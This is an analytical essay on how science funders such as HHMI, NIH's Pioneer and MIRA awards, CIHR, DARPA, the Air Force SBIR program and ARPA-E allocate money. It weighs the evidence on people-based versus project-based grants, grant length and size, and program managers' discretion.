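The HHMI group received about $600,000 a year for direct research costs, plus salary and equipment. HHMI reappointed about 80% of its investigators after five years, and they usually stayed for about 15 years. University presidents and deans had nominated them, whereas Pioneers nominated themselves. Self-nomination could attract adventurous scientists whom a dean would overlook, so a difference between the groups might reflect who entered each competition.

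Matching the R01 holders on personal characteristics reduces the selection effect, but the two groups still differ in how much money they received. Using random portfolios instead removes that difference and brings back the selection effect. To judge the effect of freedom alone, a funder would need to know what a Pioneer would have done with the same amount of money in ordinary project grants, and neither comparison shows this.

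The portfolios averaged 85 R01s for the price of 35 Pioneer awards, so one Pioneer award cost about as much as 2.4 R01s. Suppose, hypothetically, that an R01 produces 10 papers, of which 0.5 on average are hits, and a Pioneer award produces 15 papers, of which 1.5 are hits. The Pioneer award produces more of both per person, but the same money spent on R01s would produce 24 papers and 1.2 hits, which is more papers but fewer hits. If the Pioneer award produced only one hit, it would still produce twice as many hits per person as an R01, but R01s would produce more hits per dollar.

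For a funder that cares only about hits, an award that costs *k* times as much as the alternative is better value only if it produces more than *k* times as many hits. Even the well-known estimate that HHMI investigators produce 96% more papers in the top 1% would justify spending at most about twice as much per scientist. The plain difference-in-differences estimate of 44% would justify at most about 1.4 times as much.

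Results in the top tail are also the least certain when a program has only 35 people. Suppose one scientist in twenty makes an exceptional discovery during a grant. A group of 35 will then include three or more such scientists about a quarter of the time by chance. If an award doubled the rate to one in ten, the expected number would be 3.5, so an evaluator who counted three or four could not tell with much confidence whether the award had doubled the rate or had no effect. Citation thresholds help by counting many papers per person, but several highly cited papers from one laboratory may come from the same discovery.

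### Few large awards or many small ones

Several studies suggest that each additional dollar given to the same scientist achieves less than the one before. If so, a funder should spread its money more widely. Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* objects that these studies are correlational and that they count papers and citations, which are poor measures of what a funder may care about. It proposes an experiment in which NIH would randomly assign proposals to two tracks and, in only one track, favor new investigators and those with a single grant. Over time, NIH could see whether spreading the money more widely made a difference.

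A model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), discussed by Ricón, offers a theoretical argument for many small awards. In the model, a funder that wants breakthroughs does best to start many projects and use early results to decide which ones should get more money. The funder can then stop unpromising projects early instead of paying for five or seven years of work.

Ricón objects that the model assumes a fixed supply of projects. Scientists choose what to propose based on what they expect a funder to support, so they may not propose a slow, uncertain project if they think the funder will stop it after a year. Manso described the same effect of early termination. The right policy therefore depends on how soon people can tell whether a project is working. Stopping projects early is attractive when a cheap first experiment is informative, but much less so when good and bad projects look alike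 for several years.

### What finalists did without the award

The finalists are the most useful group for judging whether Pioneer research depended on the award. NIH had seriously considered them for the same award in the same years, so they were probably more similar to the winners than any group that researchers could assemble from publication records. Most of the finalists pursued their ideas at least in part without the award.

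This weakens the claim that the winners' research would not otherwise have happened. If most finalists found a way to begin without the award, many winners probably would have too. Scientists can sometimes use money from other projects, as Capecchi did for his gene-targeting work. The award may still have let scientists start sooner, work on a larger scale or attempt the parts that no other funder would support. A finalist who pursued an idea "in part" may have done only the safe work and left out what made the idea worth a Pioneer Award.

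Finalists who found other support still had funding, so comparing their results with the winners' would understate what money does for research. This comparison is still the relevant one for a funder deciding whether to create an award, because its applicants will also have other sources of funding. But when a Pioneer no longer needs an R01, NIH can give that R01 to another scientist, and the comparison will miss any discoveries that scientist makes.

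### Judging the person

People-based funding saves applicants from writing detailed plans, but the funder has to know a lot about the applicants. Warren Weaver, who directed natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation for over twenty years, left advice for new officers, which Ricón quotes. Weaver thought written recommendations were too kind to be useful. He wanted officers to visit scientists in their laboratories and homes, and to spend years building relationships with shrewd colleagues who would speak frankly about younger people. His rule leaves room for uncertain research, but officers should support only candidates of unquestioned excellence and refuse if they hesitate.

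Funders who know scientists personally can also weigh things that have little to do with science. Weaver gave the example of a man who was almost certainly the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees, but who had no job or students because he didn't bathe and swore violently. Weaver thought such things were a proper concern of the foundation. A funder that relies on impressions of character may struggle to separate them from prejudice.

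Canada had a related problem on a much larger scale. In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the country's main public funder of health research, introduced Foundation Grants, which offered established researchers up to seven years of support for a program of research and new investigators up to five. Reviewers began by judging mainly the applicant. In 2019 the agency announced that it would end the grants, after complaints about how they divided money between senior and junior researchers and between men and women.

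Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues (2019) compared men's and women's success rates across 23,918 applications to the agency in *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* Foundation Grants ran alongside project grants, which allowed a comparison of the two programs. After adjustment for age and field, men were 0.9 percentage points more likely than women to win a project grant and 4.0 points more likely to win a Foundation Grant. Applicants had chosen which program to enter, so the gap may not come entirely from the review. Still, it suggests that a funder that judges people more heavily may also give more weight to reviewers' biases about them. The study did not test whether Foundation Grant winners did better or riskier research than they would have done with project grants.

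In 2015, NIH introduced another form of people-based funding, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), through its National Institute of General Medical Sciences. A single MIRA grant supports all of a laboratory's research in the institute's field, replacing separate grants for each project. It offered scientists more time but less money, as Myers and Tham (2023) explain in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. NIH hoped that scientists would "pursue new research directions as opportunities arise" and that fewer laboratories would lose their support abruptly. Researchers had mixed feelings about trading money for time.

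MIRA could help separate the effect of freedom from that of extra money, because Pioneer and HHMI investigators get both, while MIRA holders give up some money for freedom and stability. If MIRA laboratories did as well as similar laboratories with larger project grants, money could not be the explanation. A comparison would still have to account for scientists choosing whether to accept the exchange.

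### Length separated from amount

Long grants are usually also large, which makes it hard to tell whether length itself has any effect. Myers and Tham, economists at Harvard Business School, studied 222,041 grants made between 2000 and 2012 to researchers at 150 leading American institutions. Grants of more than six years were very rare. Each additional year was associated with about $500,000 more in total funding, and fewer than 1.5% of the grants both lasted more than six years and paid less than $1 million.

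Myers and Tham therefore surveyed professors at these institutions, asking each to imagine unexpectedly receiving a grant that could be spent on any research. They set the grant's amount and length at random. Nobody had applied for the grant, so differences between the answers could not come from who sought which kind of funding. The professors chose how the grant would change their work from five options: riskier projects, greater speed, projects less related to their current work, larger versions of ongoing projects, or greater accuracy.

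A longer grant made tenured professors more willing to pursue riskier projects, but had no such effect on those without tenure, perhaps because an untenured professor with seven years of funding still has to impress a tenure committee after three or four. Long grants apparently encourage risk only when a scientist's job is also secure. HHMI employs its investigators directly, so they may have had unusual job security as well as long terms.

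Professors with longer or larger grants were less inclined to work faster, which Myers and Tham take as a sign that much of the racing in science is for resources. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand ongoing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to try projects less related to their current work. This counts against the idea that the size of generous awards encourages exploration. Neither the length nor the amount of a grant affected professors' interest in accuracy.

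All these effects were small. A realistic change of 15 to 30% in a grant's length or amount altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. HHMI lengthened its terms by 40%, from five years to seven. If the effect grows in proportion, this would persuade perhaps two or three more scientists in a hundred to take greater risks.

Professors were predicting their own behavior, and people may not know what they would do with seven years of security until they have it. In the checks Myers and Tham could make, reported salaries agreed closely with public records, and respondents differed little from nonrespondents, typically by about 5%. More importantly, the hypothetical grants varied only in amount and length. Manso's theory also depends on how the funder treats failure and whether it rewards later success, which the survey did not vary. The survey is good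 evidence against expecting much from longer terms alone, but it does not test HHMI's whole set of rules.

*In Research, Time is as Important as Money*, an article published by Springer Nature, reports that the length of a grant predicts its results at least as well as the amount. NIH made 5,467 R01 grants in 2015, 80% of them for four or five years, and gave only four years to 31% of the projects that had requested five. If NIH tended to shorten the weaker projects, length would predict success even if it didn't contribute to it.

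Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for a longer grant. They assumed that a grant's value to a researcher is proportional to *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ), where *A* is the amount, *D* is the length in years and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the researcher puts on money. They estimated γ at about 0.8, which means that professors valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in length.

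Under this formula, a professor with $1 million for five years would give up about $45,000 to spread the rest over six years. A professor with $300,000 for three years, the typical grant at these institutions, would give up about $21,000 for a fourth year. On average, professors in the survey would give up roughly $50,000 for an additional year. They evidently did not see the length of any single grant as a serious constraint, perhaps because they expected to win others. Their preferences may differ from what is best for science, since a funder might value risky work more than the scientists doing it do.

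The preference for money over time was strongest among researchers who needed expensive equipment, could easily find other funding, were impatient for results or used grants to pay their own salaries. It was also stronger among those more willing to take risks. A funder that offers longer but smaller grants to encourage risk-taking may therefore attract more cautious applicants. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how the winners work.

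## How DARPA funds research and what its record shows

The US government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency in early 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent further technological surprises, and added "Defense" to its name in 1972. While HHMI lets scientists choose their own research, DARPA gives most of that freedom to its program managers, each of whom sets a technical goal, picks the teams that will pursue it and can stop their funding. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 100 managers oversaw roughly $3 billion a year of research in 2018, all of it done outside the agency. The United States has since set up similar agencies for homeland security, intelligence, energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H), and Britain has one called ARIA.

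### A program from hiring to handover

DARPA hires its managers from universities, companies and other parts of government for three to five years. DARPA is exempt from the usual civil service rules, so it can hire quickly and pay more. One former manager reports in *The DARPA Model* that they started work three weeks after meeting the agency's director, and puts annual turnover at about 20%. Short terms bring in new ideas, and managers who will soon leave are in a hurry to accomplish something.

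A new manager talks to military officers about what they need and to researchers about what might be possible. To turn an idea into a program, the manager must answer the Heilmeier Catechism, a set of questions named after George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* explains that the agency uses them to assess every proposed program. Kirtland Air Force Base's *AF Chief Scientist* lists all eight, which in short are:

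- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
- How do people do it today, and what limits them?
- What is new about your approach, and why might it work?
- Who cares, and what would success change?
- What are the risks?
- What will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it is working?

An NIH applicant has to answer many of the same questions about a single project, while a DARPA manager answers them for a whole program before anyone has applied to join it. The question about exams matters most later, because it commits the manager to a test of success before the agency spends the money. It also puts research at a disadvantage if nobody can yet describe what success would be. Bob Douglass, a former DARPA manager interviewed for The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*, treats the questions as a useful first filter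 rather than strict rules.

The manager then needs approval from an office director and the agency's director. Another former manager recalls in *The DARPA Model* that office directors coached managers for the approval meeting and that Tony Tether, the agency's director from 2001 to 2008, made the final decision. Senior officials name broad areas of interest, but most ideas for programs come from the managers and the researchers they consult. For this reason, Windham calls the agency mostly "bottom-up" in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*.

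Once the director approves a program, DARPA publishes a request for proposals, called a Broad Agency Announcement. The manager has great latitude in choosing among the proposals and doesn't have to consult outside reviewers. A proposal that one expert loves and another hates can win if the manager believes in it. The manager can also weigh things that a panel would not score. To build the ARPANET, the computer network that led to the Internet, Robert Taylor chose a team that included the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman over Raytheon, a large defense contractor. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues report that he thought the team a better "cultural fit."

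Managers often fund several approaches to the same problem. One told Erica Fuchs, who studies technology policy at Carnegie Mellon University, that he had persuaded the director to let him fund six teams because he didn't know which, if any, would succeed. Two did, and he might have left them out if he had funded only four.

A program begun in 2006 to send data within computer chips using light shows how DARPA reduces the number of teams it funds. In the first phase, teams had nine months to build and demonstrate the devices. HP, IBM, Sun Microsystems and a group at MIT led teams in the second phase, which lasted two years and had measurable milestones every six months. In the third phase, DARPA funded only the team led by Sun, with a contract worth $44 million.

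DARPA hasn't always managed projects this tightly. In the 1960s and 1990s it relied more on choosing good people and giving them freedom, while Heilmeier and Tether insisted on milestones. Tether tied funding to "go/no-go" reviews, and a team that had missed its targets lost its funding. Under Manso's theory, the threat of early termination should discourage exploration. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues answer that at DARPA the manager does the exploring, by choosing an uncertain goal and several ways to reach it. This explains how the program as a whole can take risks, but a team that may lose its funding in nine months still has a reason to choose a method it knows will pass the review.

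DARPA doesn't operate weapons or sell products, so someone else has to take over what its programs produce. Its early space programs went to NASA, and it later had to hand its missile defense program to the Army, a move that upset some DARPA managers, as Richard Van Atta recounts in *The DARPA Model*. Other results have gone to companies. Managers try not to become a technology's permanent sponsor, and under Tether they had to plan the handover as part of the program's last phase.

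### How managers connect researchers

DARPA's rules have changed so often that it is hard to say what an imitator should copy. Fuchs (2010), in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, looked for what had stayed the same. She studied the agency's Microsystems Technology Office from 1992 to 2008, a period that included Tether's overhaul. Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by nearly half, and computer scientists complained that the old DARPA was dead. Fuchs conducted about 50 interviews with managers, academics and people in industry, and followed four technologies for making faster computer chips.

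She concluded that managers had kept working in much the same way. They asked researchers for ideas, funded people in different places who were working on related problems, brought them together, and used DARPA's reputation to persuade others to invest.

One example from the 1990s is silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles, showed a DARPA manager a graph with two data points, suggesting that the material's electrical properties changed predictably with the amount of germanium. The manager said "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which Woo faxed the next day. The manager sent Woo a small sum, then called Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who turned out to be working on the same effect, and gave Meyerson about $2 million. The manager had also heard about the material from Eugene Fitzgerald of MIT. Fitzgerald and Meyerson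 had never published or patented anything together, but DARPA required the researchers it funded to present their work to one another at workshops.

Fuchs thinks these meetings mattered because leading scientists tend to keep early results within their own institutions. In another case, a manager was discussing carbon nanotubes with Paul Robinson, the head of Sandia National Laboratories, and invited the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, who arrived within two days. Charles Lieber also came, from Harvard. No two of the three had written a paper together, so a study of co-authorship would miss their conversation even if it changed what all three did next.

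DARPA's support also made it easier to raise money elsewhere. A manager said that IBM took DARPA's funding as a reason to spend its own money, and a professor said that a DARPA grant made it easier to win one from the National Science Foundation. Under Tether, managers more often connected large companies with start-ups and universities. The manager of the chip program required every team to use a process compatible with ordinary chip factories, so that industry could use a good laboratory result.

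Some participants were less impressed. One professor complained that companies at a DARPA workshop told each other their plans and were all doing the same thing. An employee of an established computer company said little of the company's DARPA-funded work had produced anything of commercial value. A start-up founder worried that defense money would distract him from selling products.

The interviews are good evidence of what managers did, but they cannot show how the technologies would have developed without DARPA. Fuchs chose technologies that DARPA had funded, and two of the four had already reached commercial production. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Phech Colatat, which found that MIT researchers with DARPA money were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. That fits Fuchs's account, although managers may also have chosen researchers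 who were unusually willing to work with strangers.

### Where the model might work

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, who had all worked on a National Academies review of ARPA-E, argue that a field should meet three conditions before a funder uses this model there. They based the conditions on studying how DARPA and ARPA-E operate, not on comparing fields where the model succeeded with those where it failed.

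The funder needs **a practical mission that it can divide into measurable goals**, because a manager cannot run go/no-go reviews without them. DARPA's mission is national security. The authors doubt that the model would suit NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure that understanding.

DARPA's model suits immature technologies, which exist but which few people have explored. Performance often follows an S-shaped curve as people put more effort into a technology. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology nears its limits. The model fits the beginning of this curve. It is a poor fit for basic research with no application in view, which comes too early, and for improving an established product, which comes too late.

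A DARPA program manager has less to add when companies and investors are already moving good ideas toward use. In the pharmaceutical industry, for example, start-ups take drugs through early trials and then sell themselves to larger firms. Energy and defense present more obstacles. A new energy technology needs a lot of capital and has to compete with established suppliers from the start, and companies may be unable to sell secret defense products to other buyers.

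The authors also suspect that four parts of the model work only in combination: a flexible organization, programs designed by the managers, the managers' freedom to choose projects, and active management afterwards. As of 2018, nobody had tested this. If they are right, a funder that lets managers make unusual bets but never lets them stop a failing project may take on the risks without a way to control them.

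Giving one person so much power has drawbacks. A poor manager can do more damage than a poor member of a review panel, because fewer people can overrule the manager's decisions. Researchers also have to trust the manager with unpublished ideas. Managers usually leave before anyone knows whether their programs succeeded. At ARPA-E, a program director may spend up to 18 months of a three-year term designing a program whose projects then run for about three years. Leaving early may help managers take risks, since a failure need not affect their next job, but it also makes them less accountable.

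### Famous successes and missing failures

DARPA's reputation rests on a few very large successes. A report it commissioned for its 50th anniversary credits it with contributions to the Internet, GPS and stealth aircraft, and historians also credit it with a role in the personal computer and the laser. These successes are real, but people chose them as examples knowing how the technologies had turned out. To judge the model, a funder would need to know how many programs DARPA ran, how many achieved nothing important, and what other funders would have achieved with the same money.

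Even with a complete list, an agency's biggest successes may be too rare to show how well its methods work. If one program in a hundred leads to something as important as the Internet, an agency that ran 30 programs would have a 74% chance of producing nothing on that scale. ARPA-E's lack of a comparable success by 2018 is therefore weak evidence about whether it is a good copy of DARPA. DARPA's own success is also weak evidence that its methods work, because people copy the agency that had a great success and forget any that worked the same way without one.

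Failure at DARPA is hard to define. Christian Macedonia, a former DARPA manager, told The Learning Agency that every DARPA program achieves some results. The Learning Agency also reports the view that a program has failed if an ordinary agency could have run it, whatever it produced.

DARPA's best-documented disappointment is Strategic Computing, a program that spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 pursuing machine intelligence. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman described it in a 2002 book. As of 2018, they were apparently the only academic researchers DARPA had ever allowed into its internal archives, according to Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues. DARPA planned to advance chips, computer architecture and artificial intelligence software together, and to demonstrate the results in military applications such as a self-driving land vehicle. Some of the parts made real progress,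 but DARPA never managed to coordinate them, and the program did not produce machine intelligence.

One failure doesn't count heavily against a funder that expects most of its projects to fail, but it does show that an ambitious goal and a large budget are not enough, even at the agency that invented the method. The work on machine intelligence may have failed because it lacked the measurable targets that Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues require. However, they wrote their conditions long afterwards, and conditions that only explain past failures are of little help to a funder choosing a new field.

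It is also hard to measure how often results reach users. Projects at these agencies often run for only three years, but Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues note that a successful new design for energy storage might not affect the market for decades. They consider moving technology from research into use a major challenge, especially when no public customer wants it. Even with a good manager, a program's success may therefore depend partly on whether its technology has a buyer.

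Eric Gilliam, a fellow at the Good Science Project, has begun writing histories of dozens of DARPA projects, including failures (Good Science Project, *It's a DARPA-filled Week*). These histories can show what managers did and where programs went wrong, but they cannot provide a comparison group.

### Open and tightly specified topics at the Air Force

The nearest thing to a causal test comes from another defense program, the US Air Force's research awards to small firms under the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) scheme. The Air Force traditionally asked for very specific things, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added Open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need, and kept running the older, Conventional competitions alongside them.

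Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, used this overlap to compare the two kinds of competition. Their main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. In both, three evaluators independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added the scores and funded proposals from the highest total down until the budget ran out.

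This allowed a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants on either side of a cutoff. Firms that barely won are probably very similar to firms that barely lost, so a sudden difference in later results at the cutoff likely comes from the award. The researchers used all the ranked applicants, gave more weight to those near the cutoff, and allowed for results changing steadily with rank on each side of it. They found no sign that evaluators had manipulated scores to get favored firms above the cutoff, which would have been difficult because no evaluator controlled the total score.

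They estimated the effect of a Conventional award and then how much the effect of an Open award differed from it. For later military contracts outside SBIR, the Conventional effect was −8.6 percentage points, not statistically significant. The Open effect was 20 points higher, at 11.4 points.

| Result after the award | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
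| A Defense Department contract outside SBIR | 11.4 points higher | No significant effect |
| Venture capital investment | About 12 points higher | No effect |
| A patent | 8.9 points higher | Lower, but only weakly significant |
| A patent of above-median originality | 7 points higher | No effect |
| More SBIR awards | No effect | Higher, but only weakly significant |

Open awards did better even though they were smaller, about $50,000 compared with $150,000. A contract outside SBIR is the most useful measure because the military can use what a firm has developed only if it signs such a contract. The last row suggests that Conventional awards produced firms that specialized in winning more of them.

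Firms that applied to Open competitions were more likely than Conventional applicants to be in places such as Silicon Valley and to have already raised venture capital. This difference alone cannot explain the estimates, which compare winners with losers in the same competition, but awards might do more for such firms. Howell and colleagues therefore examined 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before applying to an Open one. Among these, winning an Open award raised the chance of a later military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7 points. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant after adjusting for the firms' age, size and technology. The researchers also used the variety of proposals within each Conventional topic to measure how specific the topic was. Awards for less specific topics had a better effect on patents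 than awards for narrow ones, which again suggests that the wording of the request matters.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The margins of error are wide, and an earlier draft, summarized in Buck's *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)* (2022), gave 7.5 points for military contracts and 5.2 for venture capital. The researchers were also close to the program. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell held an unpaid Defense Department position to do the study.

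The study tests top-down specification. DARPA also tells researchers what it wants, but its managers usually set a goal and let teams propose different ways of reaching it, whereas a Conventional topic describes the product that a firm should make. DARPA has also used open solicitations. More importantly, both Air Force programs chose winners by total score, and neither gave a manager the power to overrule the scores, assemble teams or move money between them, so the study cannot show whether those powers help. A DARPA manager could still conclude from it that a program should describe the problem and leave the solution to the applicants, particularly when companies may know of technologies that the funder has never heard of.

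### The argument over copying DARPA

In *No, We Don't Need Another ARPA* (2023), former DARPA managers John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt oppose creating more agencies like DARPA. They accept that DARPA funded excellent exploratory work, but they think the United States is short of diffusion, the spread of new technologies among the people and firms that could use them. They draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that in the late 1800s the United States invented less than Europe's great powers but grew quickly because it was better at adopting inventions.

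In their view, several of the steps between research and practical use no longer work well. Academic findings rarely reach people outside a small specialty. Venture capitalists want large returns within five to ten years, which suits software better than hardware, and most of the big corporate laboratories that once turned research into products have closed. Another ARPA would add inventions while the later stages of development still received too little money. They would prefer bodies like the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which in the 1920s and 1930s tested wing shapes and published the data in a form any aircraft engineer could use. They also want more staff exchanges between universities and industry, and government promises to buy new products in advance.

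Their argument is about national priorities, and they don't estimate what a dollar spent on diffusion would achieve compared with a dollar spent on an ARPA. The argument is strongest in fields where useful results already exist and nobody is applying them, and much weaker where the results don't exist yet. It also doesn't establish whether a program manager or a review panel would be better at producing those results.

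The contrast between DARPA and diffusion is also less sharp than they suggest. One of the models they recommend is SEMATECH, a consortium that American chip companies formed in 1987 to solve shared manufacturing problems. The government contributed $100 million a year for five years through DARPA. The workshops that Fuchs describes also spread knowledge between laboratories that would otherwise have kept it to themselves.

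Nobody seems to have answered Paschkewitz and Patt point by point, but others have defended the model on related grounds. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues see it as a supplement to other kinds of research funding, suited to fields that meet their conditions. They agree that getting technologies into use is a weakness. ARPA-E has a team for this, but the National Academies committee that reviewed the agency said the effort needed rethinking. *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, supports the idea that private donors could use DARPA's methods, because complex innovation requires people with different skills to work together. It also warns that many attempts to design such organizations have gone wrong.

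According to Good Science Project, two other former officials wrote about the model in the same set of articles as Paschkewitz and Patt. Jennifer Gerbi, a former acting director of ARPA-E, argued that a government needs some organizations whose staff are allowed to break things, because most officials' jobs depend on avoiding mistakes. Adam Russell asked how any ARPA can know whether its processes work.

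Buck answers that a new agency should deliberately vary how it works and assign some of the variations at random. The Air Force study was possible only because the Air Force ran both kinds of competition at once. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues suggest that existing ARPAs could vary how long managers serve, how often they review projects, and each project's length and budget.

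## ARPA-E and the choices of its program directors

DARPA managers choose projects without scores from outside reviewers, so nobody can compare their choices with what a review panel would have funded. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, collects such scores, but its program directors decide at their own discretion which proposals to fund. Its records of both the scores and the decisions are the best numbers available on the DARPA model.

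ARPA-E made its first awards in 2009 and is much smaller than DARPA. ARPA-E had about 15 program directors and a budget of $280 million a year when the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* appeared in 2017. Like DARPA, it builds each program around a technical target. For example, a 2010 program sought electric-car batteries costing no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour. Lithium-ion systems then cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour.

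Applicants begin with a short concept paper. ARPA-E had received 10,227 of these by the end of 2015 and encouraged 19% of the applicants to submit a full proposal. Outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on its potential impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants can reply to the experts' comments. The program director considers the reviews and replies, then recommends which proposals to fund. The agency's director makes the formal decision and nearly always agrees.

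### How often directors departed from the scores

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 full proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015. ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals, which had three reviews each on average. The study left out open competitions, in which several directors choose together. Goldstein and Kearney also interviewed nine current and former ARPA-E staff members.

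Goldstein and Kearney worked out where the cutoff would have fallen if each program had followed the scores. In the battery program, for example, the director chose 9 of 74 proposals, so the cutoff was the ninth-highest average score. They call a project "promoted" if the director chose it from below the cutoff.

By this definition, directors had promoted 55% of the 165 projects that finished by the end of 2015. Ranking proposals by their lowest score instead gives 52%, and ranking them by their highest score gives 47%. Twenty-eight percent of the projects fell below all three cutoffs. By comparison, NIH's institutes departed from the order of scores about 5% of the time.

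Directors gave the scores some weight. If they had ignored them, about 69% of the projects would have come from below the cutoff. Each additional point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under strict ranking. An earlier analysis of the agency's records for the National Academies found that the share of projects chosen from below the cutoff ranged from about 30% in some programs to 91% in others.

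### What directors preferred

Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. Goldstein and Kearney's estimate implies that a proposal scored 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 by its three reviewers was about 14 percentage points more likely to win funding than one scored 3.5 by all three. By a rough calculation from their tables, directors gave disagreement about a third as much weight as the average score. The NIH-funded scientists in Carson and colleagues' experiment gave it about a tenth as much weight as the average score.

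That estimate is fragile, because two or three scores are a poor measure of disagreement. When Goldstein and Kearney kept only proposals with at least three reviews, the preference for proposals that reviewers disagreed about was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for proposals with a high top score became stronger. Once they accounted for the highest score, a low score from another reviewer made little difference. Directors apparently looked for proposals with at least one enthusiastic supporter and were not put off by a critic. Some funders have formalized this by giving each reviewer a "golden ticket", which can get a proposal funded even if the rest of the panel opposes it.

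Several directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the written comments. Goldstein and Kearney therefore tested whether 15 words in the reviews, such as "novel", "risky" and "unrealistic", predicted selection. After they adjusted for the average score, only "creative" did. If one of three reviewers used the word, the proposal's chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher.

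This result is weak evidence. Only 2% of reviews contained the word, and with 15 words tested, there was about a one in seven chance that at least one would be significant at the 1% level even if none of them mattered. "Risky" and "novel" had no significant relation to selection, although ARPA-E's purpose is to fund risky, novel work. Reviewers who called a proposal risky also gave it higher scores on average, so they do not seem to have penalized proposals for risk. They may have been responding to ARPA-E's request for high-risk ideas.

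Directors also had reasons other than a taste for risk to depart from the scores. They wanted a range of approaches to each target, which a reviewer who saw only a few proposals could not judge. Some gave less weight to reviewers who were assessing work far from their own subject or were known to score harshly. Others mixed safe and risky projects. Scores for merit and impact predicted selection, but scores for the team's qualifications hardly did, so directors seem to have chosen projects more for their ideas than for the people proposing them.

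### How the promoted projects performed

Goldstein and Kearney then compared promoted projects with projects in the same program that had scored above the cutoff, adjusting for the type of organization and the size of the initial award. They looked for three early signs of progress: a scientific publication, a patent application and "market engagement", which includes private investment, a new company, a commercial product or a further government partnership. The ranges in the last column are calculated from their published standard errors.

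| Result by the end of the study | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for promoted projects | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower | 20 lower to 9 higher |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | 20 lower to 25 higher |
| Market engagement | 32% | 3.1 points higher | 14 lower to 20 higher |
| Any of the three | 75% | 4.2 points higher | 10 lower to 18 higher |
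| All three | 8% | 1.6 points lower | 17 lower to 13 higher |

None of these differences is statistically significant. When the researchers ranked proposals by their lowest score instead, projects that counted as promoted were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to show any of the three signs, though the second result is only weakly significant. In a set of 15 comparisons, one or two results this strong could easily arise by chance.

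Goldstein and Kearney conclude that directors funded more uncertain and creative ideas without significantly reducing short-term performance. But the ranges in the table are wide, so the study would probably have missed an effect even if a director's choices had cut the chance of a patent application by 20 percentage points or raised it by 25.

The larger problem is that nobody knows what the refused proposals would have produced. Suppose a director funds ten high-scoring projects and ten promoted ones, and half the projects in each group lead to patents. To make room for the promoted projects, the director turned down ten other high-scoring proposals. If seven of those would have led to patents, the program lost two patents through the director's choices, and if only three would have, it gained two. The study's data would look the same in both cases.

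If scores predict success and the directors had picked low-scoring proposals at random, the promoted projects should have done worse. They did not measurably do worse, perhaps because the directors noticed merits that the scores missed, because the scores contained little information about these early results, or because the sample was too small to show a real difference.

None of this tests the main argument for letting one person decide, which is that a few unusual choices will be extremely valuable. Promoted projects could match the others on average while producing both more failures and more major successes. A sample of 165 projects, the oldest of which had begun only six years earlier, is too small and too recent to show this. The study is also a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, and Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

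### Managing projects and ending them early

Directors continue to make decisions after a project starts. Each quarter they rate it green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a critical milestone and may not recover. According to the National Academies, directors gave green ratings in 55% of project quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. A project rated red had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next quarter.

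When a team misses a milestone, the program director discusses the reasons with the team. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower, postpone or drop it. If the team reached its target easily, the director may make the next one harder. Directors added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of projects, and in 17% they did so at least once a year on average. The true figures are probably higher, because the agency's database did not separately record changes to an existing milestone.

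Directors seldom ended a project early. The National Academies count 25 early terminations among 440 completed projects, or about 6%. The same assessment elsewhere gives 234 completed projects, which would make the rate nearly 11% if all 25 were among them. Almost all of the terminated projects were rated red at the end, but some projects recovered after several consecutive quarters rated red. On average, a project received an extra half-year and $200,000.

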